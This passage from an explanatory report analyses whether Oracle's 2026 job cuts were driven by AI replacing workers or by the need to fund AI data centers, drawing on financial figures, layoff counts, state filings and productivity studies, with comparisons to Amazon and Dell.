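CRN suggested that the list of affected roles might show where AI was "making inroads in automating once-manual tasks". But the job titles in departing employees' LinkedIn posts show only what they used to do at Oracle, not who or what does the work now.

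## Did the cuts pay for AI data centers?

The main alternative to the claim that AI replaced Oracle's workers is that Oracle cut jobs because it needed money for data centers. Oracle did have a large cash shortfall, but its job cuts probably save only $2 billion to $3 billion a year, compared with the $55.7 billion it spent in fiscal 2026, mostly on data centers and the computers inside them. Amazon's cuts also look small beside its spending, and Dell mainly sells AI equipment to others.

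### Oracle's cash shortfall

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and servers. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus capital expenditure. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its savings.

Oracle's capital expenditure was $6.9 billion in fiscal 2024, according to *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt* (Gerut, 2026). In fiscal 2026 it was eight times that. The table combines Gerut's figures for fiscal 2025 with later ones from Oracle (2026).

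| Billions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | June–August 2025 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 20.8 | 32.0 | 8.1 | 23.1 |
| Capital expenditure | 21.2 | 55.7 | 8.5 | 28.5 |
| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −23.7 | −0.4 | −5.4 |

In fiscal 2026 Oracle borrowed $43 billion and raised $5 billion by selling stock, according to Oracle (2026). The total was about twice the shortfall, and Oracle's cash balance rose from $10.8 billion to $31.3 billion over the year. Oracle was therefore in no danger of running out of money when it sent the March layoff emails, but the amount it still had to raise was a problem.

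Customer prepayments made Oracle's cash flow look stronger than it was in the latest quarter. Of the $23.1 billion in cash from operations, $11.4 billion came from customers who paid in advance under large AI contracts. Without those prepayments, free cash flow would have been about minus $16.8 billion. Oracle also sold $20 billion of new shares that quarter.

Oracle's spending is still rising. In the company's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), finance chief Hilary Maxson forecast capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion for fiscal 2027. No more than $70 billion of that should be Oracle's own cash, mainly because customers are paying for some of the equipment up front. The credit rating agency S&P expects Oracle to run a cash deficit of nearly $42 billion for the year, according to PPC Land.

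On October 28 Oracle told investors that it expects capital expenditure to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, according to *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Oracle also told them it expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029.

### How much the job cuts could save

TD Cowen, the bank that estimated 20,000 to 30,000 job cuts, said in a research note that the cuts could free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow, according to Capacity (2026). The note also estimated that Oracle's contract with OpenAI could require $156 billion in capital spending. On these figures, a year of savings would cover only 5% to 6% of that spending.

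Neither Capacity nor BenefitsPRO (2026), which also covered the note, gives a period for the saving. If the saving is annual, $8 billion from 20,000 jobs is $400,000 a job, and $10 billion from 30,000 jobs is about $333,000. At those rates, Oracle's headcount reduction of 21,000 would save $7.0 billion to $8.4 billion a year, or 13% to 15% of its fiscal 2026 capital expenditure.

Those rates are too high to believe. Oracle's revenue and operating income imply total operating expenses, including electricity and server depreciation, of about $46.8 billion in fiscal 2026. That is about $289,000 for each of the 162,000 employees Oracle had at the start of the year, which is less than even TD Cowen's lower rate. For the rates to be right, the people who left would have to have cost far more than average, but more than half of the net job losses were outside the United States, many of them probably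 in countries with lower pay.

TD Cowen may have meant a saving over several years. Over two years, it would be $167,000 to $200,000 per job per year, which is high but possible. TD Cowen may also have included savings other than pay.

SmarterArticles' *Oracle Layoffs Barely Fund AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post, gives a lower figure of $94,740, the median employee's total compensation. It cites Oracle's proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before its annual meeting. The average is probably higher, because a few very large salaries raise an average but not a median. Employers also pay for payroll taxes, equipment and office space on top of compensation.

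Oracle's accounts provide a separate check. The company spent $415 million less on sales and marketing, research and development, administration and services in June–August 2026 than a year earlier, or about $1.7 billion less at an annual rate. This excludes stock awards, which don't use cash. Those four groups had lost about 17,000 jobs by the end of May, so the saving is roughly $98,000 a year per job. The close match with the median is partly luck, because pay rises for the remaining staff hide some of the saving and these groups also have costs besides pay. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for the true figure to be $333,000.

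The next table applies four rates to 21,000 jobs. The $150,000 rate is an assumption that allows for costs the median leaves out. The last column subtracts Oracle's one-time charge of roughly $1.8 billion for severance and other restructuring costs.

| Saving per job | Yearly saving | Share of fiscal 2026 capital expenditure | First full year, after restructuring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95,000 (about the median) | $2.0 billion | 4% | $0.2 billion |
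| $150,000 (assumed) | $3.2 billion | 6% | $1.4 billion |
| $333,000 (TD Cowen, 30,000 cuts) | $7.0 billion | 13% | $5.2 billion |
| $400,000 (TD Cowen, 20,000 cuts) | $8.4 billion | 15% | $6.6 billion |

The first two rows are the realistic ones, but they hold only if Oracle does not replace the departed employees with contractors or spend the money on other staff.

Oracle's cuts probably used more cash than they saved in fiscal 2026. Many employees in the March round stayed on the payroll until about June 1. Sales and marketing spending fell by $320 million over the year, mainly because of lower employee costs, but higher employee expenses in research and development offset most of that. Oracle also paid out more than $1.2 billion under its restructuring plan. The layoffs therefore paid for little or none of that year's data centers, and any substantial contribution began in fiscal 2027.

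S&P raised its forecast for Oracle's fiscal 2027 deficit from $24 billion to $42 billion. The $18 billion increase is at least five times the yearly saving from the cuts. Oracle's capital expenditure in fiscal 2026 also exceeded its own $50 billion forecast by $5.7 billion, according to The Next Web, which equals about two years of savings from the cuts.

SmarterArticles ranks who paid for the June–August quarter as customers, new shareholders, lenders and then, far behind, workers. In fiscal 2026, lenders were the largest outside source of money, but workers also came last. Oracle's quarterly interest expense rose by $505 million from a year earlier, more than the $415 million it saved in the four groups above.

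### Why Oracle might cut jobs for such a small saving

Money could still have been the motive. Saving $2 billion to $3 billion a year through job cuts could not have paid for Oracle's data centers, but it can matter to lenders and shareholders.

Lenders compare a company's debt with its yearly earnings, usually measured as EBITDA, which is earnings before subtracting interest, taxes and the declining value of assets. Oracle's debt of $129.5 billion was about 4.3 times its EBITDA, according to an analysis on Euronext, which implies EBITDA of about $30 billion. An extra $3 billion a year in payroll savings would lower the ratio to 3.9, the same effect as repaying about $12 billion of debt.

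The difference between 4.3 and 3.9 matters because S&P's limit for Oracle's previous rating was 4. In July it lowered the rating to BBB−, one step above "junk", the common name for speculative-grade debt. Many funds can't hold junk bonds, so another downgrade would make borrowing harder and more expensive. S&P adjusts debt and earnings differently and forecasts a ratio in the mid-4s for fiscal 2027, so the calculation shows only the direction and rough size of the effect. The March layoffs did not prevent the July downgrade, but they may have left Oracle further from another.

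Oracle chief executive Clayton Magouyrk said before the March layoffs that the company was committed to keeping an investment-grade credit rating, meaning one above junk, according to Gerut. daily.dev, summarizing a CIO.com article about the TD Cowen note, reports that US banks were pulling back from Oracle's data centers and that the company's borrowing costs had roughly doubled since September. This account is secondhand, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

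Shareholders were uneasy too. In December 2025 Oracle raised its spending forecast for the year by $15 billion, and its shares fell 11% in a day, according to Fortune (2025). They rose as much as 14% in October 2026, when Oracle forecast positive free cash flow and promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional funding through May 2030. Dina (2026), in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*, presented the limit as an effort to calm investors. Savings of $2 billion to $3 billion a year would total $8 billion to $12 billion over the four fiscal years to May 2030, which is small compared with the spending but large compared with the $20 billion limit.

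Renting out AI computers earns Oracle less profit per dollar of sales than selling software, so its margins should fall as the rental business grows. Yet its operating margin, by the measure it prefers, stayed at 42% in June–August. Maxson said lower operating costs had offset the decline, partly because of "simplification and efficiency actions".

Most of that offset came from growth. Spending on sales, research and administration fell from 27% of revenue to 19%. If Oracle had spent as much as it did a year earlier, higher revenue alone would have brought the share down to about 21%. The remaining two percentage points came from lower spending, without which the operating margin would have dropped to about 40%. The cuts paid for very little construction, but they seem to have kept the margin steady.

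Oracle's preferred version of this margin overstates the financial benefit of layoffs because it includes the savings but leaves out restructuring costs such as severance. Oracle states that executives' pay depends in part on such measures, which gives management a reason to cut jobs regardless of what the company spends on data centers.

### Would Oracle have cut the jobs anyway?

Oracle could have freed more cash by suspending its dividend than by cutting jobs, and without severance costs. It paid $1.6 billion in dividends in June–August, a rate of more than $6 billion a year, or two to three times the likely saving from the job cuts. Oracle kept the dividend, and in October listed it among its priorities along with its credit rating and growth. A company desperate for cash would probably have stopped paying dividends before cutting jobs, although doing so might have alarmed the shareholders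 it was about to ask for $20 billion.

Oracle's changing business also gave it reasons to cut jobs. Revenue from new software licenses fell 15% in June–August, while cloud infrastructure revenue more than doubled. Maxson told analysts that infrastructure needs much less research and sales spending than software. The shift would reduce the need for salespeople and developers even if customers paid for every data center in full.

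This argument explains some job cuts, but it less easily explains their size and timing. Oracle had been moving to the cloud for years, but its restructuring expense rose sixfold in the same year that its capital expenditure more than doubled and its free cash flow fell from nearly zero to minus $23.7 billion. Ford's Bloomberg report, published before the March layoffs, described the planned cuts as part of Oracle's effort to manage its cash.

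The September round fits the funding explanation less well. Oracle began it with $36 billion in cash, after selling all the stock it had planned to sell. It still had a large deficit ahead, but a cash emergency alone would not easily explain another large round at that point. Financial pressure probably made Oracle's cuts larger and faster, but some of them would have happened without it.

### Amazon's spending

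In February 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion in capital expenditure for the year, much of it for AI. Its operations generated $139.5 billion in cash in 2025. Unless that amount grew by more than 40% in 2026, it would not cover the planned spending. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at six companies building AI infrastructure, including Amazon and Oracle.

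Amazon has not published how much its layoffs save. It announced 30,000 corporate job cuts in October and January. If each job cost $200,000 a year, the cuts would save $6 billion a year, or 3% of the forecast spending. At $300,000 a job, they would save $9 billion, or 4.5%. The 16,000 cuts announced in January make up a little over half of either total. The cash saving would be smaller, because Amazon pays many office employees partly in stock. Amazon also booked $1.8 billion for severance in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

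As a share of spending, this is close to the realistic estimate for Oracle, but lenders put much less pressure on Amazon. Its credit rating is far above junk, and in November 2025 it raised $15 billion in its first US bond sale in about three years, so it could easily have borrowed the $6 billion. The experts who favored the funding explanation for Amazon may still be right that it wanted to hold down other costs while spending so much on AI, but its accounts don't show that it had to.

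### Dell sells the equipment

Dell sells servers for AI data centers, so the spending that drains Oracle's cash can be revenue for Dell. In the third quarter of its fiscal 2027, which ended on October 30, 2026, Dell had $22 billion in AI server revenue and more than $132 billion in orders still to fill, according to TechRepublic. At that quarter's pace, filling those orders would take about a year and a half.

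In fiscal 2025, when its headcount fell by 12,000, Dell's capital expenditure was about $2.7 billion and its operations brought in about $4.5 billion, so it had no shortfall for job cuts to fill. The 11,000 jobs lost the following year would save $1.1 billion at $100,000 each. That is about 40% of Dell's capital expenditure, a far larger share than at Oracle or Amazon. But Dell wasn't building AI data centers on their scale, so a high ratio of savings to capital expenditure is poor evidence on its own that job cuts paid for data centers.

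AI could still have given Dell two reasons to cut costs. Dell has to buy expensive chips before it can deliver servers and collect payment, which ties up cash. AI servers, its fastest-growing product, also tend to have thin margins, because much of the price goes to Nvidia and other chipmakers. Like Oracle, Dell therefore has a reason to keep its payroll down. But its workforce was already shrinking by about 10% a year before AI servers made up much of its business, so they can't have started the decline.

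### How both explanations can be true

The need to fund AI data centers is a reason to want a smaller payroll, while replacing workers with AI is a way to get the work done after the cuts and can also determine whose jobs go.

Suppose a company wants to save $1.5 million a year to buy servers. It has two teams of 20 people, and each person costs $150,000 a year. AI tools let one team do the same work with 10 people but don't help the other team. The company lays off 10 people from the first team and buys its servers. It made the cuts to free up money, and AI let it make them without losing any work. If it hadn't needed the money, it might have kept all 20 people and had them build more products. Without the tools, it would have had to give up some work or find the money elsewhere.

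Oracle may have been in a similar position. Ford's report gave both reasons for the planned layoffs, and Oracle later wrote that AI had reduced its workforce. The small saving is not evidence against AI having replaced workers, since AI can take over a job whether or not the salary would pay for much of a data center. But replacement does not explain why Oracle cut so many jobs at once, when it could have let the number fall as people left.

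Oracle expects its free cash flow to turn positive in the first half of 2028, and its hiring after that could help show why it cut jobs. If it cut people mainly to save money and still needs their work, it should start hiring again then. If AI or the shift to infrastructure has made the work unnecessary, headcount should stay low even when Oracle has $30 billion a year to spare. Low headcount would be hard to interpret, though, because AI may be able to do jobs in 2028 that it could not do when Oracle cut them.

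## Outside evidence on whether AI caused the cuts

No one outside the companies appears to have traced lost jobs at Oracle, Amazon or Dell to AI systems that took over the work. Layoff counts, state filings and research on programmers can still help readers judge how plausible Oracle's claim to investors is that AI reduced its workforce.

### Counts of layoffs linked to AI

TradingPlatforms had counted 163,427 technology layoffs by early August and linked 91,215 of them, or 56%, to AI. The news agency IANS reported the figures in *Global Tech Layoffs Hit 1.63 Lakh in 2026* (2026), a lakh being 100,000. TradingPlatforms counted every Oracle cut as AI-related in lists it published shortly before and after. If it did the same in the early August total, 25,254 of the 91,215 came from Oracle. Removing Oracle from both totals would then lower the share to 48%, so the claim that AI was behind most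 of the year's technology layoffs would depend on Oracle's cuts.

Oracle attributed some of its cuts to AI, so excluding the company entirely would leave out too much. If only a third of its cuts were counted, roughly the share of its net job losses that were in research and development, the industry figure would be 46%.

The label is also as broad as the one Lee uses. According to Compare the Cloud, it covers AI restructuring, automation and "strategic AI pivots". Meta was on the July list partly because it had scaled back its metaverse projects to pay for AI infrastructure. Uber's 560 job cuts in July are closer to AI replacing workers, because they accompanied the automation of customer operations.

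All 17,094 of Amazon's cuts were on the July list as well. The stated link to AI was Jassy's forecast that generative AI would eventually shrink the corporate workforce, although he had denied that AI was behind the October 2025 layoffs. The total also seems to include about 1,100 jobs at two Florida sites, which have no obvious connection to generative AI.

The July figures are also inconsistent. They put AI-linked cuts at US companies at 51,076, but the cuts listed for four US companies, Oracle, Amazon, Cognizant and Meta, come to 68,248. By mid-August the leading companies were Oracle, Cognizant and Meta, according to ITEdgeNews (2026). Amazon was no longer on the list, yet the AI-linked total had risen slightly, to 91,275. Amazon's cuts may never have been in the total. Either way, the count is poor evidence about why Amazon cut jobs.

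TradingPlatforms' own staff don't treat the label as proof that AI replaced workers. Its analyst Stanislava Savisheva said many of the year's layoffs came from "strategic business decisions". A colleague said most companies still lacked AI systems that could fully replace workers, and called the layoffs "pre-emptive cost cutting measures", HR Dive reported.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the reasons employers give when they announce job cuts in the United States. This is not an independent measure of what drove each cut (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). Employers named AI for 142,393 cuts from January through November 2026, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

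| Period | Cuts for which employers named AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | about 8,600 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November 2026 | about 21,100 | 75,321 | 28% |

The November figure uses the 28% share given in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and the August–October figure is the remainder of the yearly total.

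AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because the total fell. Government cuts dropped by 92%, as Blumenfeld reported, which explains more than half of the fall in the total. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the 142,393 attributed to AI would have been 12% of them.

The changes within 2026 show how much the count depends on which companies announce cuts and what reasons they give. AI's share fell from 24% to 6% in August, although AI had not become less capable, and then jumped to 28% in November. Oracle's September layoffs and Amazon's October rounds came while the share was low, and neither company blamed AI for them. In November, the employers naming AI included consumer products makers and insurers, "not just technology companies", according to Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer.

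Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January probably aren't in the AI count, because Galetti's explanation was about layers and bureaucracy. It is harder to guess how the firm classified Oracle, which never announced the size of its layoffs.

### What employers told New York State

Since March 2025, New York's WARN notice form has included a checkbox for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Employers who tick it are supposed to name the technology. GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* found that in nearly a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering almost 28,300 workers, and none ticked the box. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported in February that Amazon was among those employers.

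Oracle's notice, for 62 workers in Westchester, came later and is dated April 2, 2026, in US WARN layoff notices. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reported in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that, according to the state labor department, only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked the box in filings up to late May, for 46 workers. Oracle therefore seems to have left the box blank, less than three months before writing in its annual report that AI had reduced its workforce.

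Both filings can be accurate. The Westchester layoffs equal 0.3% of the year's fall in headcount, and AI may have had nothing to do with those jobs. Oracle may also have been unsure what to answer. According to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), New York added the checkbox without amending the law behind the notices. Employers may not know whether they have to answer, whether their AI tools count as automation, or whether to tick the box if AI was only one of several causes.

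In its Washington state notice, Oracle described the 491 cuts there only as part of a "reduction in force and other terminations", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that Nespresso's 46 workers were about 0.2% of the laid-off workers covered by the notices. Nationally, employers cited AI for 21% of announced cuts, about a hundred times that share. Differences in place, period and industry mix probably don't explain the whole gap. Investors see public announcements and may welcome a story about AI, while an employer gains nothing by ticking the AI box on a state form. Some companies may therefore exaggerate AI's role in public, and others may leave it out of their filings.

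### Jobs more and less exposed to AI

Economists have looked for AI's effects by comparing occupations. They rate each one's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up, and check whether employment has grown more slowly in the most exposed occupations.

In a widely discussed study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to examine employment after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, according to the literature review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). The Stanford research institute SIEPR lists software developers and customer service representatives among the occupations affected. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a 19% shortfall in newer data from the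 same project.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found in company-level data that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that had adopted AI. This was mainly because the firms hired fewer juniors, not because more people left.

Oracle and Amazon each dismissed thousands of people at once, including directors and vice presidents, which differs from the pattern in the study. Dell comes closer to that pattern because it limited hiring and relied partly on attrition, but its workforce began shrinking too early for AI agents to have started the decline.

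Results from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of households, are less clear. Chandar used it and found no systematic difference in employment patterns between occupations more and less exposed to AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* follows individuals from month to month. Young people who had not been working entered the most exposed jobs at almost the same rate as before, relative to people aged 30 to 49, but the margin of error is wide enough to hide a fall of more than a quarter.

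A study that finds no clear effect of AI on employment has not necessarily ruled one out. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) reports that adults aged 18 to 64 spent only about 4% to 6% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. At such low use, AI could displace many workers without producing a change that the household survey used in the paper would reliably detect. The paper's main estimates from that survey could not exclude even "full conversion", roughly the case in which all the work people do with AI turns into lost employment.

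Federal Reserve economists calculated how many programmers there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of programmers and only the size of the industries had changed, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched*. This separates a change in demand for programmers from the slump that hit the whole technology sector in 2022. Programmer employment has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but by about three percentage points a year less than in that calculation.

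Oracle's research and development staff shrank by 14% in one year. If AI had affected Oracle as much as the average employer of programmers, it would explain only a small part of that fall. The effect at Oracle could be larger than average, since the company builds AI tools and has good reason to use them, but the rest of the fall needs a separate explanation.

These studies can't rule out large-scale replacement at a single company. Oracle's 9,000 net job losses in the United States are too few to noticeably affect national employment figures, and its other 12,000 were abroad. Lightcast economist Elena Magrini told *Human Resources Director* that the labor data did not show AI replacing workers "en masse", but she was describing the whole labor market, not Oracle.

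### What studies of developers imply for Oracle

Oracle's most specific claim was that AI coding tools let it build more software with smaller teams. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how such tools affect developers' output, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

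Developers using the full set of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects. But they put out only 30% more releases, the finished versions that go to users. People still had to review the code, test it and decide what was worth building, and AI had sped up those steps much less. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise.

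Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 30% gain as evidence that human bottlenecks protect programmers' jobs. But a gain of that size is more than Oracle would need to explain its cuts. For 43,000 research and development employees to match the output of 50,000, each would have to produce about 16% more. If each produced 30% more, about 38,500 would be enough.

This comparison is rough because not everyone in research and development writes code, and a release can be a small fix or a whole new product. Demirer and colleagues note that their data leave out software for large organizations and for companies' internal use, which includes most of what Oracle makes. Still, the study doesn't contradict Oracle's claim, and the gains it found are large enough to allow a cut of the size Oracle made.

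It also gives some support to the idea of smaller teams. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for MIT's business school, calls them "an obvious first step". A company can then put more people on bottlenecks, such as releasing and maintaining products, or form more teams, and neither requires layoffs.

He and colleagues studied a large company in a setting closer to Oracle's. The company had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 of these developers. They nearly doubled their number of pull requests (code changes submitted for review), and the company did not later reverse a larger share of them. Most of the gain was associated with how much the developers had used AI, while the order itself explained little.

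The gain was expensive, with spending on AI tools per pull request rising more than tenfold. That figure excludes one of the main tools and the time people spent on review. Comments per pull request also rose after the order.

The study makes Oracle's account of faster coding more believable, but it doesn't show that a company could cut developers and keep its output, because the company studied wanted to double the amount of code it produced. With fewer developers, each would have had more code to review. Higher spending on AI tools would also offset some of the savings on pay, which may partly explain why Oracle's research and development spending rose while its staff shrank.

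Neither study covers sales, services or administration. Two-thirds of Oracle's net job losses were outside research and development, and there is much less evidence that AI could have taken over that work.

### The argument that companies use AI as an excuse

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for cuts it made for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is common across the economy and that it explains every case they examined of software engineer layoffs attributed to AI.

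One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is Block, which announced 4,000 layoffs in February. Founder Jack Dorsey said AI had made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity". Snap's chief executive also gave AI as the main reason for about 1,000 layoffs, which followed an activist investor's campaign for cost cuts. About 150 of those jobs were in Snap's augmented reality division. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI were the cause, the cuts should have fallen on programmers and similar staff across the company instead of being concentrated in one unit.

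In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than citing financial problems. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large headcount cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put in place.

Investors give companies a reason to link job cuts to AI. Cisco's shares rose 17% in after-hours trading when it announced job cuts alongside its AI plans, according to IANS. Savisheva told the agency that markets now reward large job cuts as proof of good management if the company presents them as a turn to AI.

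Amazon and Dell can hardly be accused of AI washing, since neither company blamed AI for its cuts. TradingPlatforms, not Amazon, attributed Amazon's cuts to AI.

Oracle is a more likely candidate because it sells AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that when AI sellers announce AI layoffs, they are usually moving staff from older products to their fastest-growing one. Oracle described its restructuring to the BBC in similar terms. But after its March results, it did little to publicize AI's part in its layoffs.

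The test that Narayanan and Kapoor apply to Snap is inconclusive for Oracle. Oracle's research and development staff fell by 14%, barely more than the 13% for the whole company, while its sales and marketing staff fell by 19%. If AI coding tools had driven the cuts, research and development should have shrunk much more than the rest of the company. But sales work may be exposed to AI too, so these figures are only weak evidence against Oracle's account.

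A company can need to save money and also use AI to do the work, which is the best answer to the AI-washing argument. Evidence of financial pressure at Block or Snap explains why they wanted to cut costs, but not who or what does the work now. The 2% figure in the executive survey covers only large reductions, so AI's role could be larger than it suggests. The 21% who made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and the 39% who made smaller ones, also cut jobs because of AI, even if it had not yet replaced anyone.

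At Oracle, this answer is fairly convincing for software development jobs, where studies have measured meaningful gains, but much weaker for the other two-thirds.

### Data that would settle more of the dispute

Oracle's own records could help show whether AI replaced workers. If it did, the teams that used AI most before the cuts should have lost the most jobs and kept up their output afterwards without contractors, longer hours or new hires. If AI was mainly an excuse, the cuts should have little connection with earlier AI use, and Oracle should have dropped the work or given it to other people. For the wider economy, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* recommends publishing the hours of AI use in each occupation alongside employment figures.

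New laws may reveal some of this information. New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in 2026, though the governor had not signed it by late August. The act would require companies to report each year how many employees AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut and how many vacant positions they had left unfilled because of it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The count of unfilled positions would help show AI's effect at a company like Dell, which shrank partly by limiting hiring. But the state would publish only combined figures by industry, region and size of business, so the public would not see individual companies' reports.

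California's new law is more likely to produce information about individual companies. Employers there will have to make extra disclosures when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Oracle and Amazon both filed layoff notices in the state in 2026, so any large cuts they make there after the law takes effect in July 2027 should be an early test of the law. But as in New York, the employer will decide whether to name AI as a cause.
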